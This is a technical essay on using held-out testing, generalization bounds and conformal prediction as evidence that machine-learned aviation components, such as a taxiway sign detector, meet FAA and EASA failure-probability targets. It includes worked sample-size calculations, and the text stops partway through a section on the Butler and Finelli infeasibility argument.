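# Generalization bounds and conformal prediction as evidence for quantitative safety targets

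## Safety targets and what a statistical bound can say

A quantitative safety target is an upper limit on how often a dangerous failure may happen. Civil aviation usually states it as an average probability per flight hour, and for the worst failures the limit is about one in a billion. Engineers traditionally show that an aircraft meets such limits by combining the failure rates of its hardware parts. Manufacturers now also want to install learned components. A learned component consists of a model fitted to data, such as a neural network that finds signs in a camera image, and the processing before and after it. Several statistical methods put an upper limit on how often such a model goes wrong, but it is much less clear whether those limits can be low enough, and rest on safe enough assumptions, to show that a learned component meets an aviation target.

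### The severity classes and their targets

Each target applies to a failure condition, which is an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both publish advisory texts on failure conditions for large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) divides failure conditions into five classes and sets a probability requirement for all but the mildest, "no safety effect".

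| Class | Typical effect | Probability term | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | $10^{-7}$ |
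| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | $10^{-9}$ |

The FAA attaches the words "on the order of" to each of these limits. In practice, it may accept a calculated value up to twice the limit for a major condition and three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference. The FAA asks for no numerical analysis of them and considers that current aeroplanes meet the figure through ordinary industry practice.

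EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* has the same classes and the same limits from major to catastrophic. Its definition of "probable" has only a lower limit, above the order of $10^{-5}$, and no upper limit at $10^{-3}$. EASA has since amended its specifications, but the FAA wrote in August 2024 that its own terms matched the European ones. EASA's proposed *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) lists twenty items, none of which is a change to the probability ranges.

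Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aeroplanes of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for 60 million hours in all. At these limits, a minor condition would occur about 60 times in the life of each aeroplane, while a major condition would occur about 600 times across the fleet and a hazardous one about 6 times. A catastrophic condition would have an expected count of 0.06, or roughly a 6% chance of ever occurring in the fleet. These figures fit the FAA's verbal definitions, under which an extremely remote condition may occur "a few times" in the life of all aeroplanes of a type and an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all.

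These are averages over a fleet. The FAA divides the number of times the condition is predicted to occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type by their total operating hours. Analysts usually calculate this by dividing the probability on a typical flight by the length of that flight, so $4 \times 10^{-9}$ on a four-hour flight comes to $10^{-9}$ per hour. The exception, which matters for cameras that look at runways, is a condition that can arise only in one phase of flight. The limit then applies per flight, and the applicant may not average the risk over the hours of cruise.

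The target of one in a billion is a policy choice built on round numbers. When British regulators set safety standards for Concorde during its design in the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which gave $10^{-7}$ for all systems together. Checking that total requires analysing every system on the aircraft, so the regulators later assumed a hundred possible catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, $10^{-9}$. EASA calls the hundred an arbitrary assumption. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and reaches the same $10^{-7}$ by adding a demand for improvement. The FAA keeps the target because aeroplanes designed under it have turned out acceptably safe.

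The FAA also treats meeting the numerical target as some evidence of compliance, "but not necessarily sufficient". It forbids any single failure, however improbable, from causing a catastrophic condition. A design in which one wrong output from one network could destroy the aeroplane would probably violate that rule.

### Why software gets a process and a learned model gets a probability

Safety engineers divide a target among the parts of a system, but *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that in conventional aircraft they have done so only for hardware. Software instead gets a development assurance level, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software with no effect on safety. Each level sets how rigorously developers must write and check requirements, review the design and test the code. The FAA describes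 the aim as adequate confidence that developers have identified and corrected their errors.

Pumps wear out, so engineers can measure their failure rate by running a thousand of them on a test bench, but software does not wear out. Any fault in its code is in every copy from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering input arrives, so the natural response is to find the fault and remove it. Engineers can test everything in a simple system. For a complex one, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states of the system, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Development assurance fills that gap. Level A therefore means the software was developed with great care, but there is no accepted way to convert that care into failures per hour. The assurance level and the probability target are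 linked only through the severity of the failure condition, since a worse effect calls for both a higher level and a lower probability.

Learned models fit this scheme badly. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data largely determine how these models behave, whereas ordinary software follows written instructions. They separate three sources of error, none of which is a coding mistake. Approximation error arises when the chosen family of models contains no function that matches the true one. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample, so the best function for that sample may differ from the best one in the family. Optimization error arises when the training algorithm stops at a function that is not the best even for the sample. A flawlessly implemented network can therefore still be wrong on some share of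 its inputs. For this reason, Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components. EASA also links the two in its objectives for learned models.

It may seem odd to give such a model a failure probability at all. Once training has ended and the model no longer changes, it is deterministic: the same image always produces the same answer, and if the answer is wrong once, it is wrong every time. The randomness comes from outside. Weather, light, the route and the state of the sign decide which image reaches the camera. Pai's definition adds up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model fails:

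$$p = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs in operation, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model $f$ fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. Pai's example is a detector that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. To simplify, suppose its camera can deliver only four images, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the detector misses the sign only in the last, where snow covers half of it. Then $p = 0.01$. Although the model is deterministic, in the long run it fails on one input in a hundred.

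Pai counts every incorrect answer as a failure. An assessor concerned with a particular hazard would count only the unsafe ones, such as missed signs but not false alarms, and from here on $p$ refers only to these unsafe failures. The calculation works equally well for a conventional program, but it is more useful for a learned model because developers cannot simply find and correct the remaining errors one at a time.

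By definition, the failure probability $p$ depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs, so a supplier who quotes $p$ for a network without specifying the distribution has made an incomplete claim. $p$ is also a probability of failure per input, while the aviation targets are stated in failure conditions per flight hour. Comparing the two requires knowing how many inputs arrive in an hour and how many wrong answers it takes to cause harm.

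### Failure probability and confidence

An assessor cannot compute $p$ from the formula, because that would require listing every image that a camera will ever record. The assessor has to infer $p$ from a sample, which may be unusually favourable. Every statistical bound on $p$ therefore involves a second probability, $\delta$, which is the chance that the sample is favourable enough to put the computed limit below the true $p$. The confidence level is $1-\delta$.

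Take the statement "$p$ is at most $10^{-3}$ with 95% confidence". The $10^{-3}$ is about the model: in the long run it gives an unsafe output on no more than one input in a thousand. The 95% is about the procedure that produced the limit. If a hundred assessors each drew fresh data and followed the same procedure, they would arrive at various limits, and on average at least 95 of those limits would be at or above the true $p$. In symbols, with $U$ for the computed limit,

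$$\Pr_{\text{data}}(p \le U) \ge 1-\delta .$$

In this statement, $p$ is fixed and the 95% refers to how $U$ varies with the data. The procedure therefore doesn't give the probability that this particular model has a $p$ below $10^{-3}$. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about how likely each value of $p$ was before the test.

Suppose a detector has $p = 0.002$, twice the limit in the statement, and an assessor tests it on 1,000 independent images. The chance that it passes without a single failure is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5%. An assessor who treated a clean run of 1,000 as proof of $p \le 10^{-3}$ would therefore have a 13.5% chance of wrongly passing this detector. A valid 95% procedure must hold that risk to at most 5% for every $p$ above the limit, which requires a larger test.

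Learning theorists use the phrase "probably approximately correct" to cover both quantities. "Approximately" means that the model may have a small failure probability, and "probably" means that the bound has a small chance of being wrong. A good value of one does not make up for a poor value of the other. For example, a 1% bound on $p$ does not show that a system meets a stricter target, even if the bound holds with 99.9999% confidence.

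The FAA defines its probability terms without a confidence level. It asks applicants to account for uncertainty conservatively, which leaves the choice of $\delta$ to them and their regulator. The choice matters because if a manufacturer used a separate 95% bound for each of a hundred catastrophic conditions, up to five of the bounds could be wrong on average, and the method doesn't limit how far off a wrong bound can be.

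### Assumptions about the data

These calculations depend on how the data were drawn. The usual assumption is that data points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Test images are i.i.d. if an engineer picks each one at random from a complete archive of taxi runs, returning it to the archive each time. Twelve successive frames from one run are not i.i.d. because they are nearly identical, so if the detector misses the sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

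Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires every order of the same data points to be equally probable. Suppose the model fails on exactly one of four images, and the engineer shuffles them and tests each one once. The failure is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so the sequence of results is exchangeable. The results are not independent, because a failure on the first image guarantees success on the other three. A lens that gathers dirt through the season would break exchangeability, because failures would cluster towards the end.

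A held-out test set is labelled data that developers don't use to train or choose the model. With 10,000 labelled images, a team might train on 8,000, tune the model on another 1,000 and save the last 1,000 for the test. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, call these portions training, validation and test data. A team can easily spoil this separation by scoring twenty candidate models on the test images and keeping the best one. It has then used those images to choose the model, and some of the winning score may be luck.

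The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on its training data. A detector that fails on 0.1% of its training images and 0.6% of new ones has a gap of half a percentage point. A perfect training score proves very little about a model's error on new data, because the model can memorize its training examples.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the inputs met in operation. The detector described earlier failed only on the half-covered sign. If winter raises the probability of that image from 0.01 to 0.10, the failure probability rises tenfold, even though the model is unchanged and the test result was correct for the old conditions. This can happen within the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, because the domain may already include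 snow that now falls more often. Pai therefore wants developers to characterize the probabilities of the inputs carefully when they define the domain.

### Three kinds of evidence

An assessor can use three kinds of statistical evidence about $p$ or something close to it. Testing on held-out data means counting failures on examples not used to build the model and computing an upper limit on the failure rate from that count. A generalization bound is an upper limit on the error rate on new data. It starts with the error rate on the training data and adds an allowance for how closely the model may have fitted the training examples. If the allowance is too large, the bound is vacuous, such as an error rate of at most 100%. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers, and uses separate labelled data, called the calibration set, to make the set of answers include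 the true one at a chosen rate, such as 99% of the time.

For each kind of evidence, an assessor needs to know which targets between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-9}$ it can support, how much data that takes, and which assumptions about the data have to hold.

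## Turning an aircraft safety target into a requirement on the model

An assessor who wants to compare a limit per flight hour with a test that counts images has to work down from the aircraft to the system, then to its learned component, and then to a single output of the model. EASA published a procedure for this in 2024, and Pai has since worked through one example to get a number of test images. The arithmetic is simple, but one step assumes that the model's misses are independent. If they are not, a detector can meet its requirement while the system fails fifty times as often as its target allows.

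### EASA's procedure

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper (EASA, 2024) describes the procedure. It gives guidance on machine learning that assists a human (Level 1) or works in a team with one (Level 2), and applicants may use it to prepare for an approval until binding rules exist. The three objectives that matter most here call for a safety assessment that covers whatever is specific to machine learning (SA-01), "quantifiable generalisation bounds" (LM-04), and a check of those bounds on the test data (LM-14).

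EASA gives a nine-step example under SA-01. The applicant first describes the model's inputs and outputs exactly, then lists the ways the component can fail and chooses metrics that capture those failures. For a sign detector, the dangerous failure is a missed sign, so the metric should be the share of images containing a sign in which the detector finds none. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice because most taxiway images contain no sign, so the score would be high almost regardless of how the detector handled the images that do.

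The applicant then converts the measured value into a probability of failure. Because the measurement comes from a sample, EASA wants a margin added to it, and the generalization bound sets the size of that margin. If a detector misses the sign in 8% of its training images, and a bound limits the gap between the miss rates on training and new data to 3 percentage points with 99% confidence, the applicant has to assume a miss rate of 11%. The applicant next accounts for post-processing, which may combine several images before the system acts and so usually lowers the failure probability.

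If the bound were 6 points instead of 3, the applicant would have to assume 14%, and the post-processing might no longer bring the result under the limit. EASA expects this to happen and proposes either constraining the learning process until a tighter bound is available or changing the system's design.

EASA describes these bounds as holding "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". "Almost all data sets" refers to the confidence level. "On average over all inputs" means that errors may be concentrated in certain conditions. For example, a detector with an average miss rate of 11% may find every sign at noon and miss most of them at dusk. In the eighth step the applicant therefore examines where in the operational design domain the largest errors cluster, and limits or redesigns the system accordingly. The ninth step is to write the safety requirements.

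Under LM-04, with $E_{\text{in}}$ for the error on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ for the expected error in operation, the applicant has to state a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ such that

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big(|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|<\varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta .$$

EASA's example is a bound that widens with model complexity and narrows with more training data. EASA concedes that such bounds do not yet work well for the networks that applicants want to install. Drawing on CoDANN, its 2020 report with the company Daedalean on design assurance for neural networks, it concludes that the values for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". EASA hopes for sharper bounds and meanwhile points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on model complexity but require a large test set in addition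 to the training set. In practice, an applicant with a large network would therefore meet an objective about generalization bounds by running a held-out test.

The check in LM-14 is therefore less useful than its wording suggests. If the bound came from the training data, checking it on test data is useful because a wider gap than predicted would show that some assumption had failed. If the bound came from testing, the check adds little. Also, a test set large enough to confirm a very small error rate can establish that rate without the bound.

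EASA limits what can go wrong by initially accepting learned components only if they contain no items at development assurance levels A or B, which engineers normally assign where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. That leaves mainly major and minor failure conditions. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

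### Regulation and research since the concept paper

A research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) was already looking for methods that would satisfy these objectives. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million from the European Union. The French testing institute LNE and the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis tried out bounds on small public data sets and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and using neural networks to reproduce the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

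In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) report precise bounds on the generalization gap for moderately sized networks but inconclusive bounds for deep networks. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalization, so a model that scores better on them may generalize worse. They want applicants to supplement bounds with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction.

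Even with a precise bound on the gap, these tasks would not have come near an aviation target. The project aimed for 95% accuracy in finding damage and a 10% word error rate in transcription. If a model is wrong on 5% of its training data and the gap is almost zero, it will still be wrong on about 5% of new data.

EASA was blunter than the project's report. In its July 2024 presentation to stakeholders, it judged that the methods the consortium had tried on simple cases did not provide satisfactory bounds, and it called for work on other methods. In its own slides, the consortium describes bounds as "not sufficient guarantees to rely on". EASA still considers generalization a key enabler for higher-criticality systems.

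In late 2025 EASA opened a public consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal addresses the same two levels of AI as the concept paper and covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA does not mention generalization bounds in its summary, so it is unclear from the summary whether the requirement in LM-04 will become part of the rules. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to the regulations of each aviation domain.

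The industry standard has taken longer than EASA expected. A joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States is writing it under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. In July 2024 EASA planned for it to be ready for use in the first quarter of 2025, but Pai wrote later that year that the committee's work was still unpublished.

The FAA has started from individual applications, whereas EASA prefers to write standards first, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. All three work for helicopter and avionics manufacturers. An applicant to the FAA proposes evidence for one product, and the FAA records the agreed method in an issue paper. The paper's example is a small neural network that Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, used to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose this function because a wrong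 suggestion would do little harm, and it carried assurance level D, the lowest above "no safety effect". The company submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA envisages other applicants also starting with low-risk functions and models that no longer learn, then moving to more critical functions as experience grows.

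### From a flight hour to a sign

Pai complains that the existing guidance does not explain how to derive a valid requirement on a model from a safety target. He derives one for the emergency-braking system that contains his No Entry sign detector. The system is adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues. Post-processing checks the network's detections to decide whether a sign is really there, and a controller then warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots look for the signs anyway, so a missing warning only removes a backup. The failure condition is therefore minor, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour.

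Engineers divide such a limit using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can lead to a failure condition. Pai adds the network's misses to the usual hardware failures, as an event with its own probability. He also corrects the earlier case study, which treated a missing warning as if the warning function were lost, because a system that is working properly can still give no warning if its network does not recognize the sign.

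The learned component's budget for missed signs is $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight. An average flight in the example lasts four hours and involves two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the budget to $2\times10^{-4}$. He states this figure per taxi operation. It is equally a limit per sign, if the aircraft meets one sign on the way to the runway and another on the way back. In general, with $Q$ for the limit per flight hour, $T$ for the length of the flight in hours, $s$ for the component's share of the budget and $D$ for the number of demands per flight, the limit per demand is

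$$q=\frac{Q\,T\,s}{D}=\frac{10^{-3}\times 4\times 0.1}{2}=2\times10^{-4}.$$

A demand is an occasion on which the component has to work, in this case a sign. The share of 0.1 follows from Pai's numbers if the applicant may spread the risk over all four hours. Under the FAA's rule for conditions that can arise in only one phase of flight, the limit would be $10^{-3}$ for the whole flight, and the same budget would be 40% of it. An assessor who overlooks this rule could allow the component four times its intended share of the risk without making any statistical mistake.

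### From a sign to an image

The aircraft's speed determines how many images the detector gets. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds Pai allows for the pilot to react. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. The detector has to recognize a sign from no more than 85 metres away, which leaves it 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. The example allows twelve images per sign, so they arrive at roughly ten per second.

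The post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore overlooks the sign if seven or more images are misses. If the network misses each image independently with probability $p$, the probability of overlooking the sign is

$$q=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The first term covers exactly seven misses. There are 792 ways to place them among twelve images, and for $p=0.124$ this term comes to $1.84\times10^{-4}$. The terms for eight to twelve misses add another $0.17\times10^{-4}$, for a total of about $2\times10^{-4}$. The detector's miss rate can therefore be at most 0.124 per image. Pai sets the requirement lower, at 0.1, where $q$ falls to $5\times10^{-5}$, a quarter of the limit.

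The vote lets the detector miss one image in eight, whereas it could miss only about one in 60,000 if a single missed image were enough to lose the sign.

The threshold of six is a design choice. Requiring seven detections in post-processing would lower the tolerable miss rate to about 0.08, and requiring only five would raise it to about 0.17. A lower threshold also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger a warning about a sign that isn't there. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss rate of 0.19 using a Poisson distribution, though they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Pai's binomial formula gives $4\times10^{-4}$ per sign for those values, which is twice the limit.

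Pai only analyses encounters with a real sign, and he says that his requirements are too optimistic because they leave out false detections. False detections would need a separate conversion, because they can happen at any time, while a miss can happen only when there is a sign. A camera taking ten images per second produces 36,000 in an hour. If any one false detection could trigger the failure, a limit of $10^{-3}$ failures per hour would allow only about $3\times10^{-8}$ false detections per image.

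One of Pai's further requirements is not quite consistent with the others. He sets the tolerable share of misses per group of twelve images at 0.187, which is the mean plus one standard deviation for a detector with $p=0.1$. Three misses in twelve exceed that share. A detector that exactly meets the main requirement would miss three or more images for about 11% of signs, even though the post-processing can cope with six misses.

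### How many test images the requirement demands

To check a miss rate, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of $n$ independent measurements lies far from the true mean. With $\hat p$ for the miss rate in the test,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^{2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}\ \text{is enough.}$$

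The gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the tolerable rate of 0.124 is 0.024. Pai uses half of this gap as the tolerance, $\varepsilon=0.012$, and keeps the other half as a safety margin. He sets $\delta$ at $10^{-3}$, for 99.9% confidence. This gives $7.60/0.000288$, or 26,393 images. Without the safety margin, about 6,600 would be enough. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it doesn't use the distribution of the data, and an exact binomial calculation would need fewer images.

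The same calculation can set the size of the test set but not the training set, although Pai suggests using it for both. The inequality holds for a model that developers fix before drawing the data, whereas training adjusts the model to the data. Pai also names the union bound, which would correct for choosing among a finite number of candidate models, but his formula contains no term for the number of candidates.

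Successive frames of the same sign are not independent, so the team would need images from roughly 26,393 separate encounters, or about 13,200 flights at two signs per flight.

### When misses come together

The calculation assumes independence twice, and the second assumption is harder to defend. A test team can take its images from different days and airports, but the post-processing has to use twelve images from the same 1.2 seconds, in which the snow on the sign, the angle of the sun and the dirt on the lens hardly change. The network is deterministic and has no memory, so it will usually give the same answer to twelve similar images.

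Suppose a detector misses 1% of signs in every image of them, perhaps because snow half covers them, and misses each of the other signs in 9% of its images, at random. Its average miss rate is $0.01+0.99\times0.09$, or about 0.099, which meets Pai's requirement of 0.1. But the system never detects the 1% of signs that the detector always misses, so its failure rate is at least 1%, which is 50 times the limit of 0.02%. The table compares this detector with others that have almost the same average miss rate.

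| How the misses occur | Average miss rate per image | Probability of overlooking a sign | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 10% of images | 0.100 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.25 |
| 1% of signs missed in half of their images, other images missed at 9.5% | 0.099 | $3.9\times10^{-3}$ | 20 |
| 1% of signs missed in every image, other images missed at 9% | 0.099 | $1.0\times10^{-2}$ | 50 |
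| All twelve images of a sign give the same result | 0.100 | $1.0\times10^{-1}$ | 500 |

The second row shows that it is enough for a few signs to be much harder to detect than the rest, even if the detector is not blind to any sign.

More images would not help the detector with the snowy signs. If the camera delivered 24 images and the post-processing required 12 detections, that detector would still overlook 1% of the signs, while the formula would put the independent detector's failure probability at about $9\times10^{-8}$, nearly 600 times lower than before.

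Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series and so do not meet the binomial model's condition of independent trials. He responds that he uses the model only to specify requirements, and that verification is a separate task that has to use realistic, correlated data. He adds that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is consistently wrong. He therefore argues that any network that passes verification against all the requirements will also meet the target.

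This defence holds for the first requirement on his list, which limits the probability of overlooking a sign to $2\times10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. A team that verified it on complete, realistic sequences would discover the problem with snowy signs. The defence does not hold for the requirement on the network, a miss rate of 0.1 per image, because the detector in the third row meets that requirement and violates the first. The figure of 26,393 images applies to the requirement on the network, so a supplier who tested the network alone on that many independent images could meet the network's specification and still deliver a system that fails far too often.

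The requirement can also reject a good detector. Suppose a network always misses the sign in the first four images, where it is still too small, and always detects it in the other eight. Its miss rate is 0.33, almost three times the tolerable value, but it never overlooks a sign entirely. The average miss rate per image is useful for comparing versions of a network during development, but it is weak evidence that a detector meets the safety target or that it fails to.

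The problem gets worse with stricter targets. The next table applies Pai's calculation to the other severity classes, assuming the component's budget shrinks in proportion to the limit. The last column gives the largest share of signs that the detector could miss in every image, even if it never missed any others.

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Limit per sign | Tolerable miss rate per image, if independent | Tolerable share of signs missed in every image |
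|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 0.124 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.061 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | 0.031 | 1 in 50 million |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.016 | 1 in 5 billion |

If misses were independent, a detector could qualify for the catastrophic class by reducing its miss rate from 12.4% to 1.6%. A detector that missed 0.4% of Pai's 26,393 test images would have a true miss rate of at most 1.6%, with 99.9% confidence. But a test of this size cannot credibly support a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. Almost all of the apparent safety comes from assuming that misses are independent, which the test did not check.

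EASA addresses a related case under SA-01. When applicants install two units in parallel so that one can fail safely, EASA wants them to check that the errors of the supposedly independent units are uncorrelated. That check is even more necessary for twelve images that pass through one network in 1.2 seconds than for two separate units.

A team can avoid the assumption by counting signs instead of images. It would record all twelve images at each encounter, run the complete component with its post-processing, and note only whether the component confirmed the sign. Correlation within an encounter would then not matter, but the encounters must still be independent of each other and resemble those in operation. A detector that missed exactly one sign in 5,000 would have a 5% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure, so 15,000 encounters without a failure support Pai's limit with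 95% confidence. At his confidence level of 99.9%, the team would need about 34,500. That is not many more than the 26,393 separate encounters needed for the image-level test, and the result applies directly to the quantity that the safety target limits.

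## Testing on held-out data and the sample sizes it demands

The figure of 15,000 sign encounters comes from a formula that works for any target. An assessor needs only the number of independent trials and the number of failures among them, and can ignore how the model works and how developers trained it. But each tenfold cut in the permitted failure probability requires a test ten times as long, and at $10^{-9}$ no practical test is long enough.

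### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. It completes one trial without a failure with probability $1-p$, and $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The assessor wants $n$ large enough that a component exactly at the limit would have only a chance of $\delta$ of getting through:

$$(1-p)^n=\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}.$$

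The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 3.00, so the test needs about $3/p$ trials. At 99% it is 4.61, so the test needs about $4.6/p$. For $p=10^{-3}$ the exact numbers are 2,995 and 4,603. A component worse than the limit is less likely to have a failure-free run than one exactly at the limit, so an assessor who requires such a run will pass a component worse than the limit with probability at most $\delta$.

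The formula also gives the upper limit on $p$ after $n$ trials without a failure, which is about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a limit of 0.3%, however good the component really is. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many trials for the same limit.

For the braking system's limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ per sign, the exact number is 14,977 encounters.

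### Tests with one or two failures

A single failure does not have to end the test in rejection. If the component fails $k$ times in $n$ trials, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta .$$

This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, class it as "conservatively valid", meaning that it contains the true $p$ with at least the stated probability, whatever $p$ is. They recommend intervals of this family for certifying safety statistically. The usual version splits $\delta$ between an upper and a lower end, but an assessor needs only the upper end and can assign all of $\delta$ to it. After a test with no failures, a statistics package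 that prints a two-sided 95% interval will therefore give an upper limit of $3.7/n$ instead of $3.0/n$.

At 95% confidence, the equation gives about $4.74/p$ trials with one failure and about $6.30/p$ with two. The last column of the table shows how many trials the same target would require under Hoeffding's inequality, the formula Pai used.

| Target $p$ | No failures, 95% | One failure, 95% | Two failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | No failures, 95%, by Hoeffding |
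|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 4,600 | 1.5 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 460,000 | 15 billion |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 46 million | $1.5\times10^{14}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 4.6 billion | $1.5\times10^{18}$ |

A manufacturer may well prefer one of the longer tests, because the shortest one rejects many good components. A braking system that overlooks one sign in 20,000, four times better than Pai's limit, has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 67% if the plan allows one failure in 23,700 encounters, and to 79% if it allows two in 31,500. To have a 90% chance of passing the zero-failure test, the system would have to be 28 times better than the limit.

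The team has to choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it aims for 15,000 samples without a failure, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 23,700, passing the system if no more occur. Each plan alone wrongly passes a system at the limit 5% of the time, but combining them this way raises that to 7.6%. Allowing a further extension to 31,500 after a second failure raises it to 9.4%.

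### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs so much more data

For a target failure rate of $10^{-9}$, Hoeffding's inequality would require 500 million times as many trials as the binomial calculation. Both are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the case with the highest variance, a component that fails half the time. The variance of a single result is 0.25 for that component. For a component that fails once in a billion trials, it is about $10^{-9}$, which is 250 million times smaller.

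The number of trials needed to detect a difference of $\varepsilon$ grows with the variance divided by $\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, this ratio is $2.5\times10^{17}$ when the variance is 0.25 and $10^9$ when the variance is $10^{-9}$. Accounting for the confidence level multiplies the first figure by about six and the second by about three.

For a test with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires $1/(2p)$ times as many trials as the binomial calculation, so the excess grows as the target $p$ shrinks. Pai was checking a miss rate near 0.1, where the variance is 0.09 and Hoeffding's inequality is inefficient but usable. A binomial calculation with his tolerance would require roughly 7,000 images instead of 26,393. At the limits for serious failure conditions, an analyst who uses Hoeffding's inequality will conclude that a test is impossible when it may only be expensive.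 For a major condition, the binomial calculation requires 300,000 trials and Hoeffding's inequality requires 15 billion.

### From trials to years

Aviation targets are rates per flight hour, so an assessor can treat each hour as a trial. The next table converts the hours into calendar time for one unit running day and night and for 1,000 aeroplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity | Failure-free hours, 95% | One unit, running continuously | 1,000 aeroplanes |
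|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

A large operator could test for a major failure condition by recording data on ordinary flights while the component controls nothing. Collecting enough evidence for a hazardous condition would take half the working life of the fleet. For a catastrophic condition, the manufacturer would need data from the complete service lives of fifty such fleets.

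It doesn't help that a camera delivers thousands of images an hour. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the conversion for a program that handles $K$ inputs per hour and fails on each with probability $p$. Its chance of failing within $t$ hours is

$$P(t)=1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Ktp}.$$

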